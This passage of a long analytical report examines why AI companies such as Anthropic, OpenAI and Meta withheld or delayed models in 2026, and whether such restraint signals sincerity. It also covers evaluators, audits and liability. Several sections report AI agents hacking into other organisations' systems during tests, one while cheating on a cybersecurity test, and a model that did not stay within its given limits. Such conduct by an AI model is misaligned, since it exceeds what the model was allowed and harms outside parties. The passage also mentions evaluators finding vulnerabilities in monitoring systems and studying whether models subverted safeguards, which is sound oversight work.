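| Several advanced Claude models | Anthropic | Disclosed in November | General release | They fell short of Anthropic's safety standard |

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic loosened its framework shortly before it made the first of these decisions. In a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody if it stopped training models while others carried on. Pichai had made much the same argument about the open letter of 2023.

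Critics thought the change removed the most important part of the policy. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever triggering an alarm. Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4, its fourth safety level, by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete pointed out that the fourth level still lacked the detailed warning signs Anthropic had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and cited an October 2024 revision.

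The current policy is more specific about who decides. Sharma (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the assessment if the plan relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. A defender of Google could have used the same argument for Bard in 2023, when no published rule specified who at Google had to agree to it.

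When a company still withholds a model after loosening its rules, the decision is better evidence of what its leaders want than if a rule they couldn't easily escape had required it. But looser rules also make the company's next decision harder to predict.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its general skill with software. A model that can understand and change complicated programs can also find their flaws. The company reported that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in critical infrastructure.

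Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services and whose task was to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it was not selling generally.

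Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to try them on a less risky Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted this explanation on his blog, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

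Before the general release, Anthropic added safeguards against the harm it had named, as it had said it would. Google launched Bard while its own reviewers still considered the chatbot unready, so the Mythos decision fits concern about harm better than Google's refusals do. Critics can still take the quick release as a sign that the danger was never so great. The evidence would also be stronger if the safeguards were known to work well. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic later warned investors that people might circumvent its safeguards or that staff might disable them by accident.

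Concern about speeding up a race between AI labs probably explains much of the decision on Claude in 2022, but it explains the one on Mythos poorly, because Anthropic kept quiet about Claude and told the whole industry what Mythos could do. OpenAI was already widening access. That April, it expanded a trial programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to those who passed the strictest checks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported. The two companies faced the same kind of harm in the same month and made different decisions about access, as Google and OpenAI had done over biased text in 2020. But GPT-5.4-Cyber may have been less dangerous than Mythos, so the comparison does not show that either company was insincere.

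### Publicity, computing power and copying

A product attracts unusual attention when its maker calls it too dangerous to sell. Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision to withhold Mythos from the public could "pay off in the long run" for Anthropic, which was worth about $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. GPT-2 is the obvious precedent, but the charge of a publicity stunt is harder to dismiss for Mythos because Anthropic had far more to gain from publicity in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019.

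Anthropic's claims, however, were easier to check. Software makers can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, and Anthropic had given access to companies that could tell if the model was weaker than advertised. Inventing the danger would also have been reckless just before a share offering. These points support the claim that Mythos was dangerous but do not rule out publicity as a motive, because a powerful model is better advertised by true claims than by false ones.

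Scarce computing power could have produced a similar decision. Anthropic charged Glasswing members $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it wrote. These prices suggest that the model was expensive to run, and a company that could not serve everyone would naturally start with a few large customers. Anthropic did hold a small trial, unlike Google with Meena, but either safety concerns or a shortage of computing power would lead a company to do so.

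Anthropic's choice of partners is some evidence that safety was a motive. If it had only wanted to ration computing power, it could have charged even more or kept a waiting list, whether or not its customers defended important software. The general release in June also suggests a safety motive, because it followed new safeguards. But by then Anthropic may also have found more computers or a cheaper way to run the model, and large technology companies were attractive customers as well as useful defenders.

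Withholding a model can also protect it from copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which transfers some of the other model's abilities at much lower cost. This is harder to do in secret when the model being copied has few customers. In October, Amodei said that distillation was not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. He was more worried that a copy might inherit the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

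His denial deserves some caution, because it appeared four days before Anthropic published its share-offering documents, when he had good reason to reassure investors about cheap imitators. His other explanation also makes the commercial and safety motives hard to separate, because a copy of Mythos without safeguards would both endanger the public and compete with Anthropic.

Amodei said in the same account that Anthropic had originally planned a wide release for February and had spent the extra four months on safeguards. If so, the decision cost Anthropic at most four months of general sales, less what the partners paid. It had no visible effect on the company's income. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that revenue grew by 145% from the first quarter to the second, when Mythos was closed to most customers, and by 45% in the third, after Fable 5 had opened.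 Revenue might have grown even faster with an earlier release. But with revenue growing this fast, Anthropic could afford to wait, whereas in 2022 it had no established product to provide income.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's decisions on Astra followed its framework more closely. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, High.

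In August OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would still release the model soon but would limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

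The restriction cost OpenAI little in sales, since most customers have no use for advanced hacking tools, but its preparations cost more. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week later and improved its monitoring. It also stopped training new models for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". For a time, it had stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools.

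Publicity may also have been a motive. OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model and announced the result, and customers learn from the "Critical" label how capable Astra is as well as how dangerous. Still, the company had committed to a definition before it knew how Astra would score, and it had to do expensive work because of the label. Google never published a comparable test for the standards it set for LaMDA.

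OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dated the halt to 28 September and reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

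OpenAI made this decision when it had a strong rival. A month later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, was clearly the best model available. Under the release inequality used for Google, a strong rival should make a company more likely to launch. OpenAI held back anyway, which suggests it expected a large loss from releasing the model as it was. That loss could have been harm to others, damage to its own reputation, or both.

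The decision would make just as much sense if the product was unfinished. Businesses buy agents to act on their behalf, and an agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files or use a password it found by chance. LaMDA could hold an entertaining conversation even when its answers were false, so Google could have sold a flawed version for amusement. An agent that ignores its limits is hard to sell for any serious purpose, so an "unsafe" agent differs little from one that is "not ready".

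### Meta's delay and the fear of liability

Meta gave less detail about its decision. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He was taking part in a debate over Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the delay supported his argument that companies could manage the risk individually. The stated reason may still be true, but a general reference to safety is about as informative as Google's statements on LaMDA. A test result or a published threshold would have been much better evidence.

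The timing suggests that legal risk was another reason for both Meta and OpenAI. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Executives then had to consider lawsuits and investigations that had been hypothetical in the spring. A company can blame a customer who uses its chatbot to commit fraud, but it has nobody else to blame, except perhaps a contractor, when its own agent breaks into someone's computer during a test.

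Fear of liability after these incidents cannot explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, about three months before the first disclosures. It could explain part of what OpenAI and Meta did in September. But the incidents were also new evidence of danger, so concern about safety would have grown in July too, and either motive would have been a reason to delay.

The incidents also changed how reputational risk works. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quoted Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". When Tay failed in 2016, the embarrassment was mostly Microsoft's. If the public now blames the whole industry, a company gains less by withholding its own model and more by persuading competitors to withhold theirs. Anthropic's calls for a general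 slowdown could therefore be both sincere and in its own interest.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share offering, is a legal document that describes the cost of withholding models. No developer's legal document describing this cost was available for the earlier cases. OpenAI has no equivalent because it plans to put off its own listing until 2027.

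According to Sharma, Anthropic told investors that it decides on releases case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use based on its assessments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reported that the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with companies without similar constraints. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quoted another risk, that Anthropic might discover a dangerous ability after releasing a model and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

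The filing gives some idea of how large these costs are. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Older models brought in less than a fifth, and a company that released nothing for half a year would have only older models to sell. Wang and Soni (2026), who had seen an earlier draft of the filing, reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic called a continuous series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

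A short delay looks affordable by comparison. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised that by 10% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion in sales. Mowshowitz counted more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Sharma proposed that boards plan for a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and Anthropic could pay for one on these figures. However, it had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and those bills continue during a pause. The bigger danger is that customers switch to a rival and do not come back.

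These warnings are better evidence of what withholding models could cost the company than of its intent. Like Alphabet's much shorter warning in 2018, they are partly there to protect against shareholder lawsuits, and risk factors filled 93 of the document's 335 pages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic also warned about the consequences of releasing unsafe models, including lawsuits.

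Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and that it would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. The draft also made the more hopeful claim that the market would reward safe and reliable AI, though Anthropic admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. If the market does reward caution, withholding a dangerous model is good business and reveals little about whether Anthropic would make a real sacrifice.

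Outside shareholders have limited power to force Anthropic to launch a model. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. These arrangements protect decisions to withhold or release a model equally, so much depends on what the founders want.

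### The delays announced in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later, Amodei said that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, starting in January instead of November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no specific incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

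Amodei announced both a postponement of training and some withholding of models. The postponement is not withholding as this report has used the term, because there is no working model to keep from anyone. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic had put off the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards. The company also delayed full internal use of one model for more testing and monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

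The six-week delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens had already moved from teams that build models. Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic did more on its own than Mowshowitz's reading of the filing had implied it would. But smaller research projects continued, and customers had new products to buy because the company had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

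Investors did not seem alarmed. The Greek edition of HuffPost, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8% as the news spread. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have expected a longer delay. Still, the rise contrasts with the fall in Alphabet's shares in February 2023, and it does not support the idea that a company's shares always fall when it slows down.

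The announcement was also less surprising than its timing suggested. Anthropic had already disclosed in the October filing that it had postponed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month, though it is unclear whether this was the same delay or an earlier one. The company said it did so to protect the model's weights and its intellectual property from theft. It had both a safety reason and a business reason to improve security, since a stolen model could be used for attacks and would let a competitor skip years of expensive research.

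### What is documented now

Outsiders studying Google's refusals in 2020 had only a sentence about "safety and bias" and, years later, the memories of former employees. For the decisions of 2026, the public has a definition of the Critical threshold that OpenAI wrote before testing Astra, a long technical account of a model that Anthropic was not generally selling, and the titles of the officials who approve its releases. Anthropic has also given the date it had planned to release Mythos widely, which makes the delay easier to measure, although that date comes from Amodei himself.

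Cannibalization was a plausible reason to withhold models before 2023, but it explains little about Anthropic's later decisions. The company earns almost all its revenue from AI tools and has no older business to protect. Its new models do replace its earlier ones, but customers who want something better would otherwise go to a rival. Meta still depends on advertising, so the motive is possible there, though nothing Zuckerberg said suggests it.

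Most of what is known about the 2026 decisions comes from the companies' own announcements and filings. The court case over search brought out private emails that Google would not have chosen to publish, but no comparable collection shows what Anthropic's executives said to each other about Mythos in February, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule. Meeting a threshold shows that a model was dangerous enough to justify restraint, but not that the danger persuaded the people in charge.

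An agent that acts without permission gives a company reason to delay release out of concern for the public, fear of lawsuits and the wish to sell a reliable product, so it has become harder to tell these motives apart in such cases. Limits on internal use are slightly better evidence of concern about the danger itself, because they slow the company's own research without improving a product already on sale. But the summer's break-ins happened during tests, before any customer was involved, so a lawyer worried only about the company's liability would have recommended the same limits.

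## When voluntary restraint can be believed

Political scientists have studied how governments judge one another's intentions from outside. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a state that mobilizes its troops in a crisis. Because mobilizing is expensive, other states take it as a sign that the government means what it says. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it shows intent because someone without that intent would not accept the expense.

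CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), which described four ways a signal can be costly.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
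| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later actions can offset the price | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

An honest company loses nothing by making a public promise, but the promise restrains a dishonest company only if breaking it would hurt that company. Google promised in 2023 to publish a report on every significant new model it released. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, cited reporting that Google had broken this promise, and warned that companies may have more reason to break such promises as models improve. A more capable model may earn more, so delaying its release would lose more revenue.

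Money spent on a testing laboratory is gone whether or not the company acts on the results, so it shows what the company was willing to spend but gives it no further reason to behave well. Installment costs, which a company pays over time, can keep reassuring people as long as outsiders can see when the company stops paying. Reducible costs, which a company can later recover, are the most ambiguous, since a company might invest in interpretable models because it expects them to sell.

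### CSET's reading of Claude and the quarrel at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions* used Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 as an example of installment costs. It argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up possible revenue. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper said Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause. The paper contrasted this with OpenAI's attempt to signal responsibility by publishing a system card for GPT-4.

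Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so she had praised a competitor of the company she helped oversee. A forum commenter, ConstableJelly (2023), argued that she had written the passage as a CSET researcher, for policymakers, and was not telling companies what to do. Sam Altman took it as criticism of OpenAI and confronted her. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New Yorker* report, he then spoke to directors one by one about replacing her. The directors compared what he had told them and concluded that he had misrepresented some of their views. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

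Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By her account, the board was already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him, so the paper was at most one cause of his dismissal in November 2023. He returned within five days.

The paper's reading of Claude's delayed release has a more basic problem than the quarrel, because most of the people the delay might have reassured did not know about it at first. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that not all signals are intentional. But the paper also said that Anthropic aimed to promote industry norms, not to recover its losses through a larger market share, and so asserted the motive that the cost was supposed to prove. If Anthropic's reputation for caution later brought in customers, the delay better fits what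 CSET calls a reducible cost than an installment cost.

### When a cost proves sincerity

The main objection to costly signals is that an insincere company may accept the same losses, for instance to build a brand. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that a costly act proves only that the person expects to gain more from it than they lose, so it works as a signal only if faking it would bring a net loss.

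Let *c* be the cost of withholding a model, *b* the benefit to the company's reputation, recruitment and sales, and *s* the value the company places on preventing harm for its own sake. A sincere company withholds the model if *s* + *b* > *c*. An insincere one has no *s*, so it withholds the model only if *b* > *c*. Observers can tell the two apart only when

*b* < *c* < *s* + *b*

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that withholding a model costs a company $1 billion and improves its reputation by an amount worth $0.3 billion. A sincere company also values preventing the harm at $0.9 billion, so it withholds the model for a total benefit of $1.2 billion. An insincere company gains only the $0.3 billion, so it releases the model. If a reputation for safety becomes worth $1.5 billion, both companies withhold the model, and observers can't tell from that decision which one is sincere.

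By this test, Anthropic's quiet decision in 2022 is better evidence of sincerity than its well-publicized decision on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because the company had less to gain from a sacrifice that few people knew about.

*Undermining Mental Proof* also notes that economists have used costly signals to explain lavish advertising that contains no information. A firm that spends heavily to promote a product shows that it expects the product to sell. Withholding a model can work the same way, because customers may take it as a sign that the model is powerful. The signal could then be both costly and accurate, but it would be evidence of the model's abilities rather than the company's concern for safety.

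Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, examined how easily a signal can be faked. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle can't do the same. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours. Published ethical principles are more like the colours, since any company can write them. The employees who write them may be sincere, but the principles may still be a poor guide to what the company will do, because other people decide on launches.

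Rosenstock warned that companies might also, even by accident, "launder" signals through academic channels. Readers expect a scientific paper to share information honestly and may forget that the company publishing it has a commercial interest. A company can also gradually lower the standard it means by a vague term such as "adequate safeguards" without anyone being able to say when it broke its word.

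A signal can also lose its value once people reward it. Rosenstock cited Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If investors and governments reward companies for withholding models, a company could announce that it is holding back something it never intended to sell.

Even a reliable signal may not remain true. Patell and Guest were writing about whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI against them, but two of the problems they identified also apply to companies. An insincere actor can feign restraint until breaking its word is worth much more. A sincere actor's intentions can also change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. Anthropic has far more revenue at stake than it had in 2022, so its early decision is an uncertain guide to what it would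 do now. Patell and Guest thought that costs which change an actor's incentives were more promising than costs which only convey information. The sales Anthropic gave up in 2022 only conveyed information, because losing them gave it no reason to withhold its next model.

### Whether motive matters

Some would say that this attention to sincerity is misplaced, because self-interested restraint protects people as well as any other kind while the interest lasts. They would add that self-interest may last longer than conscience, which can weaken when a company needs money or changes its leaders. The philosopher Russell Hardin, whom Rosenstock discussed, similarly held that people can trust someone who has a selfish reason to take their interests into account.

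Google's handling of its chatbot supports much of this argument. From 2020 to 2023, Meena and LaMDA could not mislead anyone outside the company's tests, whether executives were worried about users or about bad publicity. Google held back despite years of pressure from the chatbot's creators, and continued to do so after they resigned. It also waited several times as long as Anthropic did with Claude, although Anthropic's restraint probably owed more to principle. The two companies opened access to their chatbots within a week of each other in March 2023. But the comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had less reason to wait once OpenAI had started a race.

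Google's reversal also shows that restraint based on self-interest can be relied on only while the interest lasts. Google's interest changed within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Anyone relying on its caution in November 2022 would have needed to know the motive to predict how soon that caution would end.

The opposing view is that motive also determines which dangers a company guards against. Fear of embarrassment makes a company careful about errors the public will see, such as a chatbot's insults. It gives the company much less reason to look for dangers internally, and some reason to hide any it finds.

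The 2026 break-ins are a good test of this. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Keeping a model from customers is enough to prevent most embarrassment, but it would not have prevented this. OpenAI was embarrassed once the incident became public, and it tightened its monitoring. Self-interest thus corrected the problem, but only after the harm, which would be too late for a catastrophe.

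Good motives would not have been enough either. Rosenstock preferred the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, which requires a person to be competent and to treat other people's reliance as a strong reason to act. OpenAI could have cared a great deal about containing its agents and still failed to contain them.

A company's motives therefore matter most when outsiders can't see what it is doing, because self-interest can provide most of the restraint when they can see and penalize its conduct. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, wrote in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had lost the dispute with Altman, but their conclusion rests on their experience of a board that was supposed to control a company and, according to Toner, learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

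### Conditions and test results

If a company states in advance what would make it withhold a model, as frontier safety frameworks do, outsiders have less need to trust its motives. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called these if-then commitments. He admitted that many were vague and lacked extensive justification, but compared them to an early version of a product, which a company improves by using it. Waiting for mature research on AI risk could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

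A company that expects to revise its rules is only loosely bound by them, as Anthropic demonstrated when it dropped its pledge to pause. If a company adopted a clear condition that it could not rewrite, it would not matter whether it had done so out of vanity, conscience or a wish for publicity. Such a condition would also stop a company from citing "safety" to withhold a harmless product that threatened its existing revenue. Today's frameworks do this only as long as the company chooses not to change them.

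Published test results let outsiders check whether a condition applies. They would also reduce the worry that a company withheld a model for publicity, because it could not easily exaggerate the danger of a model that others had tested. They would also help distinguish a dangerous model from an unfinished one.

But a company often controls what outsiders publish. METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The tests are also limited, since a model can pass every one and still behave badly for customers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings where researchers obtained them.

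### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Altman matched a pledge by Dario Amodei to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators with this access could watch training and question staff, whereas earlier evaluators had mostly tested a model shortly before its release.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping this promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public. Other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing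 Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needed approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Labs motivated by fear of embarrassment tend to overlook this sort of hidden danger. OpenAI may redact confidential material from Apollo's reports, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

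Money and pressure on staff could also weaken these arrangements. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, but whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

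Evaluators have found faults even with limited access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If evaluators can publish such faults, a company that cares only about its reputation has a reason to fix them. It would then matter much less whether executives feared harm or embarrassment. Commercial motives would still matter, because a company that can choose its evaluators can choose lenient ones.

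### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, making a shared commitment that included outside evaluation. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* described four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

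In CSET's terms, the accord ties the companies' hands, but weakly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. A company can therefore claim to comply after a shallow review. The board committee would help only if executives told it what it needed to know, which Toner says did not happen at OpenAI. Companies' motives still matter, because a company that wanted to ignore the accord would lose little beyond some public goodwill. The security think tank CNAS (2025) had already predicted that companies' voluntary promises to share information with the government would probably be insufficient as transparency became more expensive.

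Illinois has replaced part of this goodwill with a legal duty. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 and will apply whether a company cares about safety, wants good publicity or objects to the audits.

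Even with the audits, some motives will still matter. An auditor who checks compliance can find that a company broke a rule, but may have no power to object that the rule was too weak. Companies that commission their own auditors also have a reason to prefer friendly ones. The revenue threshold would have excluded Anthropic in 2022, when it already had a powerful chatbot.

AVERI, an organization that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026, argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish. It supported the Illinois bill and has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits. Google DeepMind has described a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. If a developer prepares a model for a particular test, the result becomes a less reliable measure, an example of Goodhart's law. Hiding the prompts makes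 such preparation harder.

### Liability and agreements among rivals

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. When victims can trace and prove the harm, a company that cares only about profit has much the same reason to be careful as one that cares about its users. Liability does less to prevent small harms that nobody sues over, and it fails for the largest harms because a company can't lose more than it owns.

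Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. (These figures are invented.) The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. A purely selfish company would therefore release the model. Even under the strictest liability, a company's motive still matters for catastrophic risk unless a regulator can stop the release beforehand.

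Coordination addresses the fear of losing to a competitor. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab gets 5 if it releases alone and 3 if both labs hold back. If an agreement imposes a penalty *p* on any lab that releases, holding back is the better choice against a rival that holds back when

5 − *p* < 3, so *p* > 2

If its rival releases, a lab gets 0 by holding back and 1 − *p* by releasing, so a penalty above 1 is enough to deter release. Any penalty above 2 therefore leads both labs to hold back whether or not they care about safety, and neither needs to trust the other's motives. The labs would still need a way to detect violations, which is one reason to want evaluators inside them. The White House accord provides for regular meetings on standards but no penalty.

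Such an agreement would have removed the pressure that led Google to release Bard. It might also have suited Google for commercial reasons unrelated to safety, since a ban on public chatbots in 2022 would have protected its search advertising from OpenAI. Agreements between rivals to withhold products can harm consumers as well as protect them, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Tying the agreement to published danger thresholds and outside tests would make it harder for an incumbent to use it to block a competitor's harmless product.
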